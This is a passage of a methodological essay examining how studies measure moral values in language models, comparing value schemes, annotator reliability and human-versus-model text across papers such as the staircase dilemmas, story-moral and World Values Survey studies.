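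The study's measurements of the models are now mainly of historical interest. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Mixtral answered only about three quarters of the dilemmas. The study also shows that the choice of theory determines the main result, and this finding doesn't depend on which models the researchers tested.

### Do models' preferences run in circles?

Wu and colleagues also had nine models choose between the two actions at every step, with the earlier steps and the model's own earlier choices in view. They scored each value by how often a model chose it when it was on offer:

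preference score = (times chosen / times on offer) − 0.5

A score of 0 means the model chose the value half the time. GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from −0.232 at the first step to −0.164 at the last, which means it chose liberty roughly 27 percent of the time at first and 34 percent at the end.

A plain count of chosen values would have ranked the values differently. Liberty was an option so often that choosing it even 27 percent of the time comes to more than 1,700 choices. Sanctity was an option only 1,115 times, so its count would be lower even if it were chosen every time. Yet most of the models had a higher preference score for sanctity than for liberty. The score corrects for how often GPT-4o included each value when writing the dilemmas.

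Most models ranked the foundations in the order care, fairness, sanctity, authority, liberty, loyalty. Under Schwartz's list, universalism came first and benevolence second, even though benevolence was the most common value in the actions. Security and self-direction followed, and power and hedonism came last.

Schwartz's list, the finer scheme, also showed a shift that MFT didn't. As the dilemmas became harder, the models' MFT scores for care stayed between 0.13 and 0.24. Under Schwartz's list, their preference for universalism tended to grow while their preference for benevolence weakened. GLM-4-Air's benevolence score, for example, fell from 0.232 to 0.136. MFT's care category covers both relatives and strangers, so concern can shift from one to the other without changing the care score. But the later steps describe different situations, and those differences may explain the shift.

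Wu and colleagues' most striking claim is that the models' preferences are non-transitive. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should also prefer tea to juice. A person who picks juice over tea has preferences that run in a circle, and no ranking can describe them. These are the win rates they give for a circle under MFT:

| Comparison | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
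| Care over sanctity | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Sanctity over fairness | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Care over fairness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Care ranks above sanctity, sanctity ranks above fairness, and care ranks narrowly above fairness, so the comparisons are not circular. All three models fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness.

The figures do suggest something weaker. If each value had a fixed strength that decided every contest, the odds would multiply. This is the assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results. For DeepSeek-V3, the odds of care beating fairness would be

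(0.59 / 0.41) × (0.57 / 0.43) ≈ 1.9

which corresponds to a win rate of about 66 percent. The actual rate was 52 percent. A single strength for each value therefore describes the model's choices badly, even though it can still put the three in order.

Some models have circular preferences among the values on Schwartz's list. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose self-direction over conformity (0.61) and conformity over stimulation (0.83), but stimulation over self-direction (0.60). GLM-4-Air and Gemini 2.0 Flash show the same pattern.

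These circles may rest on very few dilemmas. The three models' win rates for self-direction against stimulation are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which would be consistent with only five dilemmas between the two values. For tradition against stimulation, five models score exactly 0.50 and Claude scores 0.25, which would be consistent with only four. The paper also gives contradictory results for tradition and conformity, a pair that appears in several of the circles. In its table, tradition beats conformity in every model listed, with rates of 0.64 to 0.73, but in its text, models favour conformity over tradition at 0.81.

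The longer list also makes chance circles more likely, because ten values can form 120 groups of three and six foundations can form only 20. The 16,510 steps are also spread over 45 pairs of values instead of 15, so each pair gets an average of about 370 comparisons instead of 1,100. In the same dilemmas, a researcher who used only MFT would have found near ties, while one who used only Schwartz's list would have found contradictions.

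A more basic difficulty is that the dilemmas that set care against sanctity aren't the same as those that set sanctity against fairness. Conformity might mean queuing in one story and covering for a dishonest boss in another, and a sensible person could prefer it only in the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable moral principles and imitate statistical patterns according to context. The models' choices do depend on context, but so would those of anyone whose principles are more specific than a list of ten values.

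### From Anthropic's taxonomy to 48 moral values

Researchers who adopt an existing scheme often shorten it, and choosing what to cut is also a choice of scheme. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) studied how GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash argue about blame. They took 1,000 contested posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs of models each gave a verdict with a short explanation. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and tried again for up to four rounds.

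To label the explanations, the researchers started from the taxonomy's clusters, of which they count 276 in one place and 267 in another. They then cut the list in several steps:

1. The two researchers and three language models sorted each cluster as moral, epistemic, aesthetic or instrumental. The 110 that at least four of the five called moral stayed on the list.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash used those 110 to label explanations of 100 dilemmas, five times over, to find out which values turned up consistently.
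3. The researchers went through the list by hand and removed values that overlapped, were too broad, or were rare and irrelevant to such quarrels.
4. They merged 16 values that tended to occur together, which left 48.

This is a reasonable way to get a list that suits family quarrels, but it removes much of what made the taxonomy different from the older schemes, including accuracy, clarity and thoroughness. "We've only heard one side of this" is a good reason to withhold blame, but none of the 48 categories fits it well, so these results can't show whether the models' judgments of people reflect a concern for evidence.

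Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled every explanation with up to five of the 48 values. GPT-4.1 appealed more often than Claude to consent and personal boundaries, personal autonomy, and honest communication, and less often to constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence. The contrast between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash was similar but larger. When those two debated each other, for example, "empathy and understanding" appeared in 24 percent of GPT-4.1's messages and 31 percent of Gemini's.

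Under the five original foundations, much of GPT-4.1's side of this contrast would disappear, because appeals to autonomy would have no category. The limit of five labels also matters, because constructive dialogue, reconciliation and emotional intelligence are so similar that one paragraph about talking things through could receive all three, leaving only two labels for everything else.

The models' different verdicts may explain some of the difference in values. In the first round of the debates, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 79 percent of cases and Claude in 56 percent. A model that thinks someone was entitled to say no will naturally mention that person's boundaries. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that two models appeal to more similar values when they agree on the verdict. Comparing only explanations that reach the same verdict on the same post would show how much of the difference remains.

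### How much the labels overlap on a second reading

To check the labels, the researchers had other annotators label the explanations again. They measured the overlap between two sets of labels with the Jaccard index, the number of values in both sets divided by the number in either:

*J*(*V*₁, *V*₂) = |*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂| / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

Two sets of five values that share three have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. If they share four, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

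| Second reading of the same explanations | Average overlap with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash again | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its random variation turned down to zero | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 0.55 |
| One of the researchers (100 explanations) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen consider this level of agreement between annotators good enough for studying averages, and with 48 categories it is far better than chance. But when two models agreed on a verdict, the labels on their explanations had an average overlap of only 0.42 to 0.48. Changing the annotator of a single explanation therefore alters its labels almost as much as switching to another model's explanation with the same verdict, which is the kind of difference Sachdeva and van Nuenen want to explain.

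Random errors of this kind tend to average out over thousands of messages, but an annotator's habits do not. The researchers repeated their agreement analysis using GPT-5's labels and again found that models' values are more alike when their verdicts match. The contrast between GPT-4.1's emphasis on autonomy and Claude's emphasis on dialogue rests on Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, so it has less support.

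They also tested whether the fineness of the categories affected the result. Their modified index gives partial credit, *w*, for two different values from the same higher-level cluster:

*J*_modified = (*E* + *wM*) / |*V*₁ ∪ *V*₂|

*E* is the number of exact matches, and *M* is the number of remaining values that can be paired within a cluster. Suppose two explanations have three labels each. They share two labels, and the third is autonomy in one and consent in the other. The ordinary index is 2/4, or 0.50. If autonomy and consent belong to the same cluster and *w* is 0.5, the modified index is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

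In the debates, partial credit barely changed the overlap. For Claude and GPT-4.1, it raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.50 when they agreed and from 0.32 to 0.35 when they disagreed. The overlap was still higher when they agreed even with full credit for values in the same cluster. Near-synonyms in the list therefore don't explain the finding about agreement, although both versions of the test use the same taxonomy.

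### Which comparisons hold the text fixed?

These studies answer different questions because they keep different things constant.

| Comparison | Is the text the same? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, MFT labels against Schwartz labels | Yes | The scheme |
| Chiu and colleagues, five theories | Yes | How the 301 values are sorted |
| Either study, one model's choices against another's | Yes, apart from each model's own earlier choices in Wu and colleagues' later steps | The model |
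| Wu and colleagues, the three sides of a circle | No | The pair of values and the dilemmas |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, one model against another | Same posts, different explanations | The model, its wording and often its verdict |

Only the comparisons in the first two rows isolate the effect of the scheme. Those in the second row do so less directly, because the researchers sorted value words that GPT-4 had already supplied instead of reading the dilemmas again with an MFT codebook. Any consideration that GPT-4 missed is therefore absent under all five theories.

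Fixed actions are useful for comparing models because they are labeled before any model chooses, so a model can't gain extra labels for care by using a warm tone. But the label describes the action, not the model's reason for choosing it. Handing a found wallet to the police might express respect for authority or a wish to go home. Explanations in a model's own words do give reasons, but the model's style and verdict then affect the comparison.

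### Checking a finding against a second scheme

The most direct check is to label the same texts again under another scheme, rather than convert the existing labels with a crosswalk. A few hundred texts are enough to show whether a large lead remains under the second scheme. The second scheme should differ in kind from the first, for example Schwartz's values alongside an inductive taxonomy, because comparing two schemes with the same gaps won't reveal the values both leave out.

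Some checks need no new labels at all:

- Report how many texts received no label, and read a sample of them. A concern that keeps turning up there belongs in the scheme.
- Repeat the ranking with the values grouped and ungrouped.
- Give both the share of texts and the share of labels, and state any limit on labels per text.
- For choices between actions, divide by how often each value was on offer.

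Differences between schemes can be judged against the differences that come from changing the annotator under a single scheme. If switching from one labelling model to another moves a value by five percentage points, a four-point shift between schemes means little. Conservation's narrow lead in Wu and colleagues' data fails this test because it disappears under DeepSeek-V3's labels.

The high priority their models give to other people's welfare is more consistent across the two schemes. Care ranks first among the six foundations in Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), and universalism and benevolence take the top two places among Schwartz's ten values. The apparent low priority given to freedom is less consistent, since liberty ranks fifth of six under MFT but self-direction ranks fourth of ten under Schwartz's scheme. Even the welfare result relies on a single set of three annotator models, which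 labelled the actions under both theories. If they labelled actions as kind too often, changing the scheme would not have revealed the error.

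## Do models express different values from people when both are sorted by one scheme?

Other people's welfare ranked first in the models' responses to Wu and colleagues' dilemmas, but it might have ranked first in people's responses too. To find out whether a model's priorities are unusual, researchers need human text on the same material, sorted by the same scheme.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) found that people and language models both tended to reject utilitarian answers to complex dilemmas, and that models were more sensitive to personal framing. Comparing verdicts isn't enough to show whether people and models express the same values, because two writers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and only the text shows which reasons they gave.

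### The moral of the story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of the same stories. They took a Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, including a Dutch detective story and Japan's *The Woman in the Dunes*, and machine-translated the summaries so that each was available in all 14 languages, making 196 passages. For each passage, three people from the matching country each wrote a moral, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the role of a native speaker, each wrote one moral per passage, which gave 392 model morals.

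The same two models then used the MoVa prompt to mark each of Schwartz's ten values as present or absent in every moral. (The main text lists GPT-4o as one of the annotators, but an appendix lists o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in its place.) The table shows the percentage of morals marked with each value. The bottom row shows the average number of values per moral, calculated from the other rows.

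| Value | GPT-4o's labels: people | GPT-4o's labels: GPT-4o | GPT-4o's labels: Gemini | Gemini's labels: people | Gemini's labels: GPT-4o | Gemini's labels: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 17.3 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Self-direction | 16.2 | 42.9 | 33.2 | 42.0 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 | 33.2 | 26.5 | 29.3 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Universalism | 13.9 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 39.8 | 36.2 |
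| Conformity | 6.8 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Stimulation | 5.3 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Tradition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Values per moral | 0.83 | 1.74 | 1.21 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.82 |

GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 percent of the human morals and 2.6 percent of the models' morals. Gemini found none in 4.8 percent of the human morals and 0.1 percent of the models'. The 0.1 percent figure must be wrong, because one moral out of 392 is 0.26 percent, but the true figure is clearly close to zero.

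### What survives a change of annotator?

Gemini assigned well over twice as many labels as GPT-4o. The two annotators agreed on 85.3 percent of their yes-or-no decisions, but most of those agreements were that a value was absent. Corrected for chance, their agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.5. The difference between their label totals is about 15 percent of all decisions, so nearly all the disagreements must be values that Gemini assigned and GPT-4o did not.

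Wu and Piper also report a rank correlation of 0.867 between the annotators, so the two put the values in a similar order of frequency. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the frequencies themselves match. Both annotators found security more often than any other value in the human morals, but GPT-4o found it in 17 percent of them and Gemini in 65 percent, so neither figure is a usable estimate of how often people draw lessons about security.

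Both annotators labelled more values in the models' morals than in people's, but the size of the gap depends on the annotator. GPT-4o's morals express about twice as many values as human ones by GPT-4o's labels, but only about a fifth more by Gemini's.

Wu and Piper conclude that models overuse common values such as security and benevolence, and underuse rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. Both annotators, GPT-4o and Gemini, did find hedonism and power less often in both models' morals than in people's, although GPT-4o labelled only 16 human morals and five model morals as power. Achievement doesn't fit the conclusion, because GPT-4o found it slightly more often in Gemini's morals than in people's, and Gemini found it more often in both models' morals. The result for tradition also depends on the annotator. Gemini found it less often in the models' morals than in people's,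 while GPT-4o found it more often when the two models are combined.

Security appears in a larger share of model morals than of human morals under both annotators, but so do most of the common values, because the models' morals have more labels. When Gemini is the annotator, security makes up 27 percent of all labels for people and 25 percent for each model, so by that measure the models express it slightly less. Benevolence and self-direction are safer examples of values the models express more, because each makes up a larger share of both models' labels under both annotators.

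The claim that models draw on a narrower set of values than people also holds under both sets of labels. The effective number of codes, which Tamme and colleagues used to measure codebooks, is 7.7 for people, 5.9 for GPT-4o and 6.3 for Gemini under GPT-4o's labels, and 8.0, 7.0 and 7.3 under Gemini's. However, we would expect some difference because 588 different people wrote the human morals and only two models wrote the rest, and one person who wrote 196 morals would probably repeat themselves too.

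### Why do the models' morals get more labels?

One possible reason is that researchers gave people and models different instructions. They asked people for the story's central lesson and pointed them to a short guide on writing morals. They asked models for a moral that would "reflect values that are important and widely accepted in your culture". A model that followed this instruction would mention more values, and more popular ones, than a person who wrote down what the story taught. Wu and Piper didn't test for this, so the gap could be largely due to the prompt.

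The paper's preferred explanation is that models signal common values more explicitly than people do. The published morals for the Dutch detective story illustrate this. The word "justice" appears in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals, such as "Justice ultimately prevails, and wrongdoing will inevitably pay the corresponding price." In a sample of 14 human morals for the same story, four are about making mistakes, for example "Even an old hand can make a mistake."

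The results for the detective story could equally be explained by the scheme suiting the models' prose better than people's. The annotators' definition of universalism lists justice as an example, and that is the word GPT-4o uses most often for this story, so its morals are easy to label. None of the ten values covers the lesson that experts can be wrong, though humility, on the list of nineteen, comes closest. A person who writes that moral may be just as clear about what matters as a model that praises justice, but the person's moral gets no label.

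Researchers could separate the two explanations by having an annotator name the values in both sets of morals without a list, or by using a second scheme with categories for knowledge and judgment. Wu and Piper did neither, though they mention the limits of Schwartz's categories. They read some of the labelled morals and found that the annotators tended to agree on explicit statements and disagree on more abstract ones. This supports their view but doesn't test it, because they read only selected examples.

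Gemini's extra labels seem to support them too. If people often imply values without stating them, an annotator that infers more should leave fewer human morals unlabelled, as Gemini did. But some of these labels are hard to defend. For example, Gemini applied the tradition label to a moral about internal conflict bringing down a civilisation, which has nothing to do with respect for custom. An annotator with many false positives also makes two groups look more alike, as the error formula predicts, so Gemini's smaller gap may be no closer to the truth than GPT-4o's.

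The length of the morals could also affect the value counts. "Even an old hand can make a mistake" expresses one idea, while many of GPT-4o's morals add a second clause about courage or protecting loved ones. The value counts don't control for length, but Wu and Piper did control for it in another part of the study, which measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Before any controls, GPT-4o's morals were closer to a typical human moral than two human morals were to each other, by 0.042 on a scale where 1 means identical. Controlling for length, story, language and measuring method reduced that difference to 0.019. The stories and languages were the same on both sides, so length probably accounts for much of the drop.

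Cleaning the answers may have made this worse. Wu and Piper told GPT-4o to correct the grammar of the morals and keep only the first sentence of each. The models had already been told to write a single sentence, so this rule is more likely to have shortened people's answers. A value someone mentioned in a second sentence would then be lost.

Of the possible explanations, the study did most to address annotator bias. If each annotator favoured its own prose, Gemini should have found the most values in its own morals, but it found slightly more in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o found many more values in its own morals than in Gemini's. That could be favouritism, or GPT-4o's morals may state their values more plainly and a strict annotator may be more sensitive to the difference.

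The two annotator models could still share a preference for machine-written prose. Human readers seem to have this preference. When Wu and Piper asked people to choose between two morals for a story, without saying who had written them, people preferred GPT-4o's to human ones, including those by people from their own country. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier experiment with students' and GPT-4's answers to moral questions, attributes a similar preference to style. If polished wording also makes a value easier to notice, both annotators would find more values in the machine-written morals for that reason alone. Wu and Piper acknowledge that labels from people would strengthen the result.

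The researchers discarded about 12 percent of the human morals for looking too much like the models' answers, and collected replacements. This was a sensible precaution against participants who had used a chatbot, but it probably also removed some answers that people had written themselves. One discarded moral was "Violence and revenge can lead to everyone's downfall," which a person could easily have written.

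The filter can't explain the whole gap under GPT-4o's labels. Even if every discarded moral had expressed a value and every replacement had expressed none, undoing the filter would reduce the unlabelled share of human morals only from about 36 to 24 percent, still far above the models' 2.6 percent. Under Gemini's labels, only 4.8 percent of human morals have no value, so the filter could in principle account for all of them. Wu and Piper repeated their similarity analysis with the discarded morals included and got the same results, but that check didn't cover the values.

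### Stories about the same pictures

In *Tales of Morality* (Rezapour, Jeoung and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o received the same instructions, which removes the main weakness of Wu and Piper's comparison. The researchers chose 59 photographs that earlier participants had rated for the five original moral foundations, up to ten for each virtue and each vice. Online workers wrote 456 short fictional stories about the photographs, and GPT-4o wrote the same number for each version of its prompt.

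The stories differed sharply in tone. In response to a photograph of someone voting, a person wrote about Frank, who votes in his local moose lodge's election and adds his ballot to the three already there, probably cast by the board. GPT-4o wrote about a town full of anticipation, where an elderly widower votes while thinking of his late wife's hopes for unity.

Rezapour and colleagues scored each story in two ways. First, they counted words from a list of 4,636 moral terms. Second, they combined the embeddings of all the words for each foundation, such as care, into a single point and measured which points each story was closest to. By the second method, the human stories were spread fairly evenly across the foundations, while GPT-4o's were concentrated on care.

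They also tried to change GPT-4o's emphasis. Some prompts gave it the human writers' own scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and others gave it an extreme profile, such as 5 for one foundation and 0 for the rest. Care remained dominant. The emphasis is therefore less likely to have come from the wording of one prompt. It is also less likely to have come from the subject matter, because the choice of photographs was even-handed.

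It's less clear that the scores measure care. GPT-4o's stories had a more positive tone and more words about helping others, and either could bring a story closer to the care point regardless of the characters' motives. Rezapour and colleagues compared the foundations found in each story with those people had seen in the photograph, and the results suggest that the scoring was weak.

| Foundations compared | People's stories | GPT-4o's stories | Two random selections |
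|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.293 | 0.204 | 0.20 |
| Top two | 0.425 | 0.508 | 0.40 |
| Top three | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.60 |

The figures in the first two columns come from the embedding method and GPT-4o's basic prompt. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the number of foundations. Two random selections of three foundations out of five share 1.8 on average, or 0.6 of the three. The top foundation in GPT-4o's stories matched the photograph about as often as chance would predict. People did somewhat better, but both were close to chance when the top three foundations were compared.

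Perhaps the human writers ignored the moral content of the pictures, since nobody had asked them to think about it. But a method that can't detect much in human stories would also spread them evenly across the foundations, so part of that even spread could be noise. The concentration on care in GPT-4o's stories is harder to explain as noise, because noise should not favour one foundation. It probably reflects how GPT-4o writes, which might show a concern for care or just a generally warm tone. If people labelled a hundred human stories and a hundred GPT-4o stories without knowing which were which, they could resolve much of this uncertainty.

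### Why 4.0 and 1.48 are not comparable

*Values in the Wild* seems to offer a much larger comparison. Huang and colleagues report an average of 4.0 AI values and 1.48 human values per conversation. Their annotator found at least one value in Claude's messages in 98.6 percent of conversations, and in users' messages in 45.1 percent.

The annotator counted implied values for Claude but not for users, because the researchers wanted to protect users' privacy. In one of the paper's examples, a user is choosing between a resort and a campground for a reunion and wants everyone to come. The annotator should record "family bonds", which the user mentions, but not "economic inclusivity", even though the user alludes to the cost. If Claude had recommended the campground so that everyone could afford to come, the annotator could have recorded "economic inclusivity" for Claude.

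Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it explains the difference. They also counted the values Claude stated outright, which allows a closer comparison, and reported the results for each type of reply. Weighted by how common each type was, these figures imply that Claude stated at least one value in about 52 percent of conversations. That is close to the 45 percent for users, so most of the original gap came from the counting rule.

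The same rule also affects Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Claude concentrates on a few service values while people express a more even variety. They attribute this difference to Claude's constant role as an assistant, but the two lists of most common values look much more alike when both include only stated values. Helpfulness, for example, falls from 23.4 percent of conversations to 2.5 percent.

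| Claude, stated only | Users, stated only |
|---|---|
| Thoroughness 4.0% | Authenticity 3.8% |
| Transparency 3.7% | Efficiency 2.6% |
| Clarity 3.1% | Clarity 2.2% |
| Intellectual honesty 2.6% | Professionalism 1.5% |
| Helpfulness 2.5% | Directness 1.5% |

Even these two columns follow slightly different rules, because the prompt for Claude also excluded routine politeness and professionalism. Claude also has more occasion to explain why one option is better, since users mostly ask for things and Claude mostly supplies them, often at greater length. People giving advice would be a better comparison for Claude than people asking for it.

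### One model in six languages

Researchers can also use one scheme to compare the text a model writes in different languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Model, Many Morals*. They used the eMFD, the moral dictionary with graded weights, and translated it into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper's revised version tests 13 open models, including some from 2026, on moral dilemmas in these languages and English.

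The analysis of values used the reasoning of Qwen 3.5 27B, the model with the best average score. It treated each sentence as a step and averaged the dictionary's weights for the words in it. The level of moral vocabulary stayed fairly high through most of the steps in English and Chinese reasoning, was lower throughout in Hindi, and fell sharply towards the end in Russian.

These differences may come from the dictionary as much as from the model. The eMFD's weights come from English news, and a translated word doesn't necessarily have the same moral weight. Russian and Arabic words also take many more forms than English ones, so a translated list may miss more of them. The cross-language scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities. The dictionary would be the likely cause if people's reasoning about the same dilemmas also scored low in Hindi, and the model would be the likely cause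 if people's reasoning scored as high in Hindi as in English.

Farid and colleagues compare the models with people only on their verdicts. On dilemmas judged by native speakers of each language, the models' average F1 was 0.75 in English and only 0.32 in Hindi. The kinds of reasoning varied less across languages. When another model sorted Qwen's explanations by ethical theory, judging actions by their consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where duty came first. A model can therefore give similar kinds of reasons in two languages while agreeing with native speakers' verdicts in only one.

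### What would a fair comparison hold constant?

The question about lending money to a brother would make a good test. Researchers could give the same message to several hundred people and several models, and ask each for advice in, say, 60 to 80 words. Either all of them or none of them should be told to express widely accepted values. The people should give advice, as the models do, because someone asking for help has less reason to mention values than someone offering it.

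The way researchers collect human answers affects the comparison as much as the prompt does. Screening out human answers that resemble a model's will exaggerate the difference between people and models. Researchers could avoid this by having people write under supervision, or by using advice that people wrote before chatbots were common. They should also apply any editing to both human and model answers, and check that it doesn't remove more from one set than the other.

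The labelling then needs one rule for implied values and an annotator that doesn't know who wrote each answer. Hiding the author's name may not be enough, since a model's style often reveals that a model wrote the answer. Researchers could lightly polish the human answers and roughen some of the models' answers, without changing the reasons given, to see whether the labels change. People should also label a sample of both the human and the model answers, because the annotator's error rates may differ between the two.

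Comparisons of variety should also account for the number of sources, since 300 answers from one model are repeated samples from a single source, unlike answers from 300 people. Researchers would need many different models to test whether models in general are more uniform than people. To study one model, they should compare it with individual people who have each answered many questions.

Some of this wouldn't need new data, because Wu and Piper have released theirs. Anyone could compare human and model morals of the same length, restore the discarded answers, or have people label a few hundred morals without knowing their source. Testing the effect of the instructions would take slightly more work, because the models would have to write new morals without being asked for widely accepted values.

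## What does a count of value labels say about the model that wrote the text?

Suppose a fair comparison found that a chatbot appeals to honesty in 60 percent of its replies about family and money, while people do so in 40 percent of theirs. The count alone would not be enough to show that the chatbot puts honesty first, or that honesty is one of its values.

A model prioritises honesty over security if it usually chooses honesty when it can't have both. Suppose 20 of the chatbot's replies concern people who would lose money by telling the truth, and in 17 of them it advises keeping quiet. Honesty may still be its most common label overall, even though it usually chooses security when the two conflict. *The Staircase of Ethics* reports circular choices, which suggest that a model may not have a single order of priority.

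Holding a value is a further claim, about the model's conduct in general, including when nobody has raised the subject.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model often expresses honesty | A reliable count and a standard for "often" |
| It prioritises honesty over security | Many different cases in which the two conflict |
| It holds honesty as a value | Honest conduct across tasks and wordings, including when dishonesty would pay |

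### Four ways to raise a count

The mix of topics can change a count even if the model's replies to each topic stay the same. Suppose two copies of a model both express honesty in 50 percent of replies about relationships and 10 percent of replies about tax. If relationships are the topic of 80 percent of one copy's replies and 20 percent of the other's, and the rest are about tax, the copies will express honesty in 42 and 18 percent of their replies overall.

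The values expressed in a reply can also depend on those the user expresses. If the man with the brother writes, "He has always stood by me, and loyalty matters more to me than money," a considerate reply will probably mention loyalty. If he writes that he is afraid of missing the rent, the same model's reply will probably mention security. Anthropic's 2026 study therefore controlled for users' values as well as task and topic.

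The prompt can have the same effect. A bank might instruct its chatbot to mention the risks of every loan, and the replies would then get a security label whether they recommended lending or advised against it.

Training can also teach a model a style of writing. If the people who rate its replies like having their feelings acknowledged, the model may learn to open with "That sounds really hard", and an annotator may label this as care. Another model could give the same advice without that opening. Training that makes replies longer also gives annotators more text in which to find values.

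Researchers can't avoid these problems simply by switching to another measure, because each of the main alternatives to counting labels has its own weakness. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that different ways of questioning models and reading their answers could give different results.

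| Measure | What the model does | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label count | Writes replies | The values readers meet | Depends on topic, user, style and annotator |
| Questionnaire | Rates statements one at a time | What it endorses when asked | It can endorse everything |
| Forced ranking | Puts statements in order | What it ranks higher in the abstract | No situation, and a long list to handle |
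| Choice of action | Picks one of several options | Which option wins in a described case | Options differ in more than their values |

### 106 models answer a survey

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 people. They marked each question as counting for, counting against or having no bearing on each of Schwartz's ten values. A question about whether children should learn obedience, for example, might count for conformity and against self-direction. They then added up each model's answers to get a score for each value.

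Each model answered every question in 625 invented situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. That makes about 150,000 queries per model. The paper's total of 31.8 million is twice what this implies, perhaps because the models answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues profiled in detail were further from every country's population than any two countries were from each other. About 92 percent of the gap came from the models' average position, and the rest from how widely their answers varied. The researchers conclude that models have an intrinsic value system, concentrated in a narrow core outside the range of human populations.

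The survey shows that models answer differently from people. But the study seems to pool each model's answers across the invented situations, while the people answered as themselves, so some of the difference may come from the situations.

The scores for individual values also need checking. Nine of the twelve closed models in the main table scored highest on stimulation, which is as surprising as its high rank among Reddit users. The stimulation score may be based on very few questions. In tests on two small models, nearly every change in it was a multiple of one eighth, while most other values changed by much smaller steps.

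The figures also do not clearly support the claim that advanced models are more concentrated. On a two-dimensional map of the scores, the closed models had an average spread of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest models, had the widest spread, at 0.480.

The evidence that models have a stable core of values is even weaker, because part of it comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in tweets. Both were often consistently wrong, but a model can repeatedly misread a joke without holding any value that explains the mistake.

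The study is more useful as evidence that value scores change easily. A targeted prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for a meaningful shift, based on typical differences between national populations. On a second dataset, prompting without retraining moved 17 of 20 scores (ten values in each of two small models) past that threshold. Either model's score in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its score in another.

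Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most across the invented situations, while those for universalism and benevolence changed little. This is some evidence that the models consistently emphasize other people's welfare, at least when answering survey questions. Asking the models to reason step by step shifted the scores slightly, by 0.056 for hedonism, and reduced their overall sensitivity to the situations by about 12 percent.

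The extra training that turns a basic language model into an assistant also shifted its average position on the survey in every model family compared, but the direction differed between families. A survey alone can't show whether this training changed what the model would choose or only how it answers surveys.

### Sorting 140 statements

A questionnaire lets a model agree that honesty, loyalty and security are all very important. Q methodology, which psychologists developed to study people's points of view, prevents this by making respondents rank statements against each other. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 35 people with 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

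Everyone sorted the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. The columns had fixed sizes:

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The top column holds only eight statements, so adding another means moving one down. The people sorted the statements on screen, while the models wrote out all 140 statement numbers in order and a program divided the list into columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies randomly. This produced 240 sorts in total.

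The researchers then looked for groups of people who had sorted the statements similarly. They found three viewpoints, which they called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Removing any one person hardly changed the viewpoints. The participants lived in 22 countries, but 35 people can't represent humanity. Zheng and colleagues treat the viewpoints only as a reference for this sample and set of statements.

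To compare models with people, they turned each set of sorts into a map that places related statements close together. They measured how well two maps matched in two ways. Procrustes similarity rotates one map to fit the other as closely as possible, then correlates their coordinates. The other measure correlates the distances between pairs of statements in one map with those in the other. A score of 1 on either measure means the arrangements are identical. The table gives some of the results at temperature 0.

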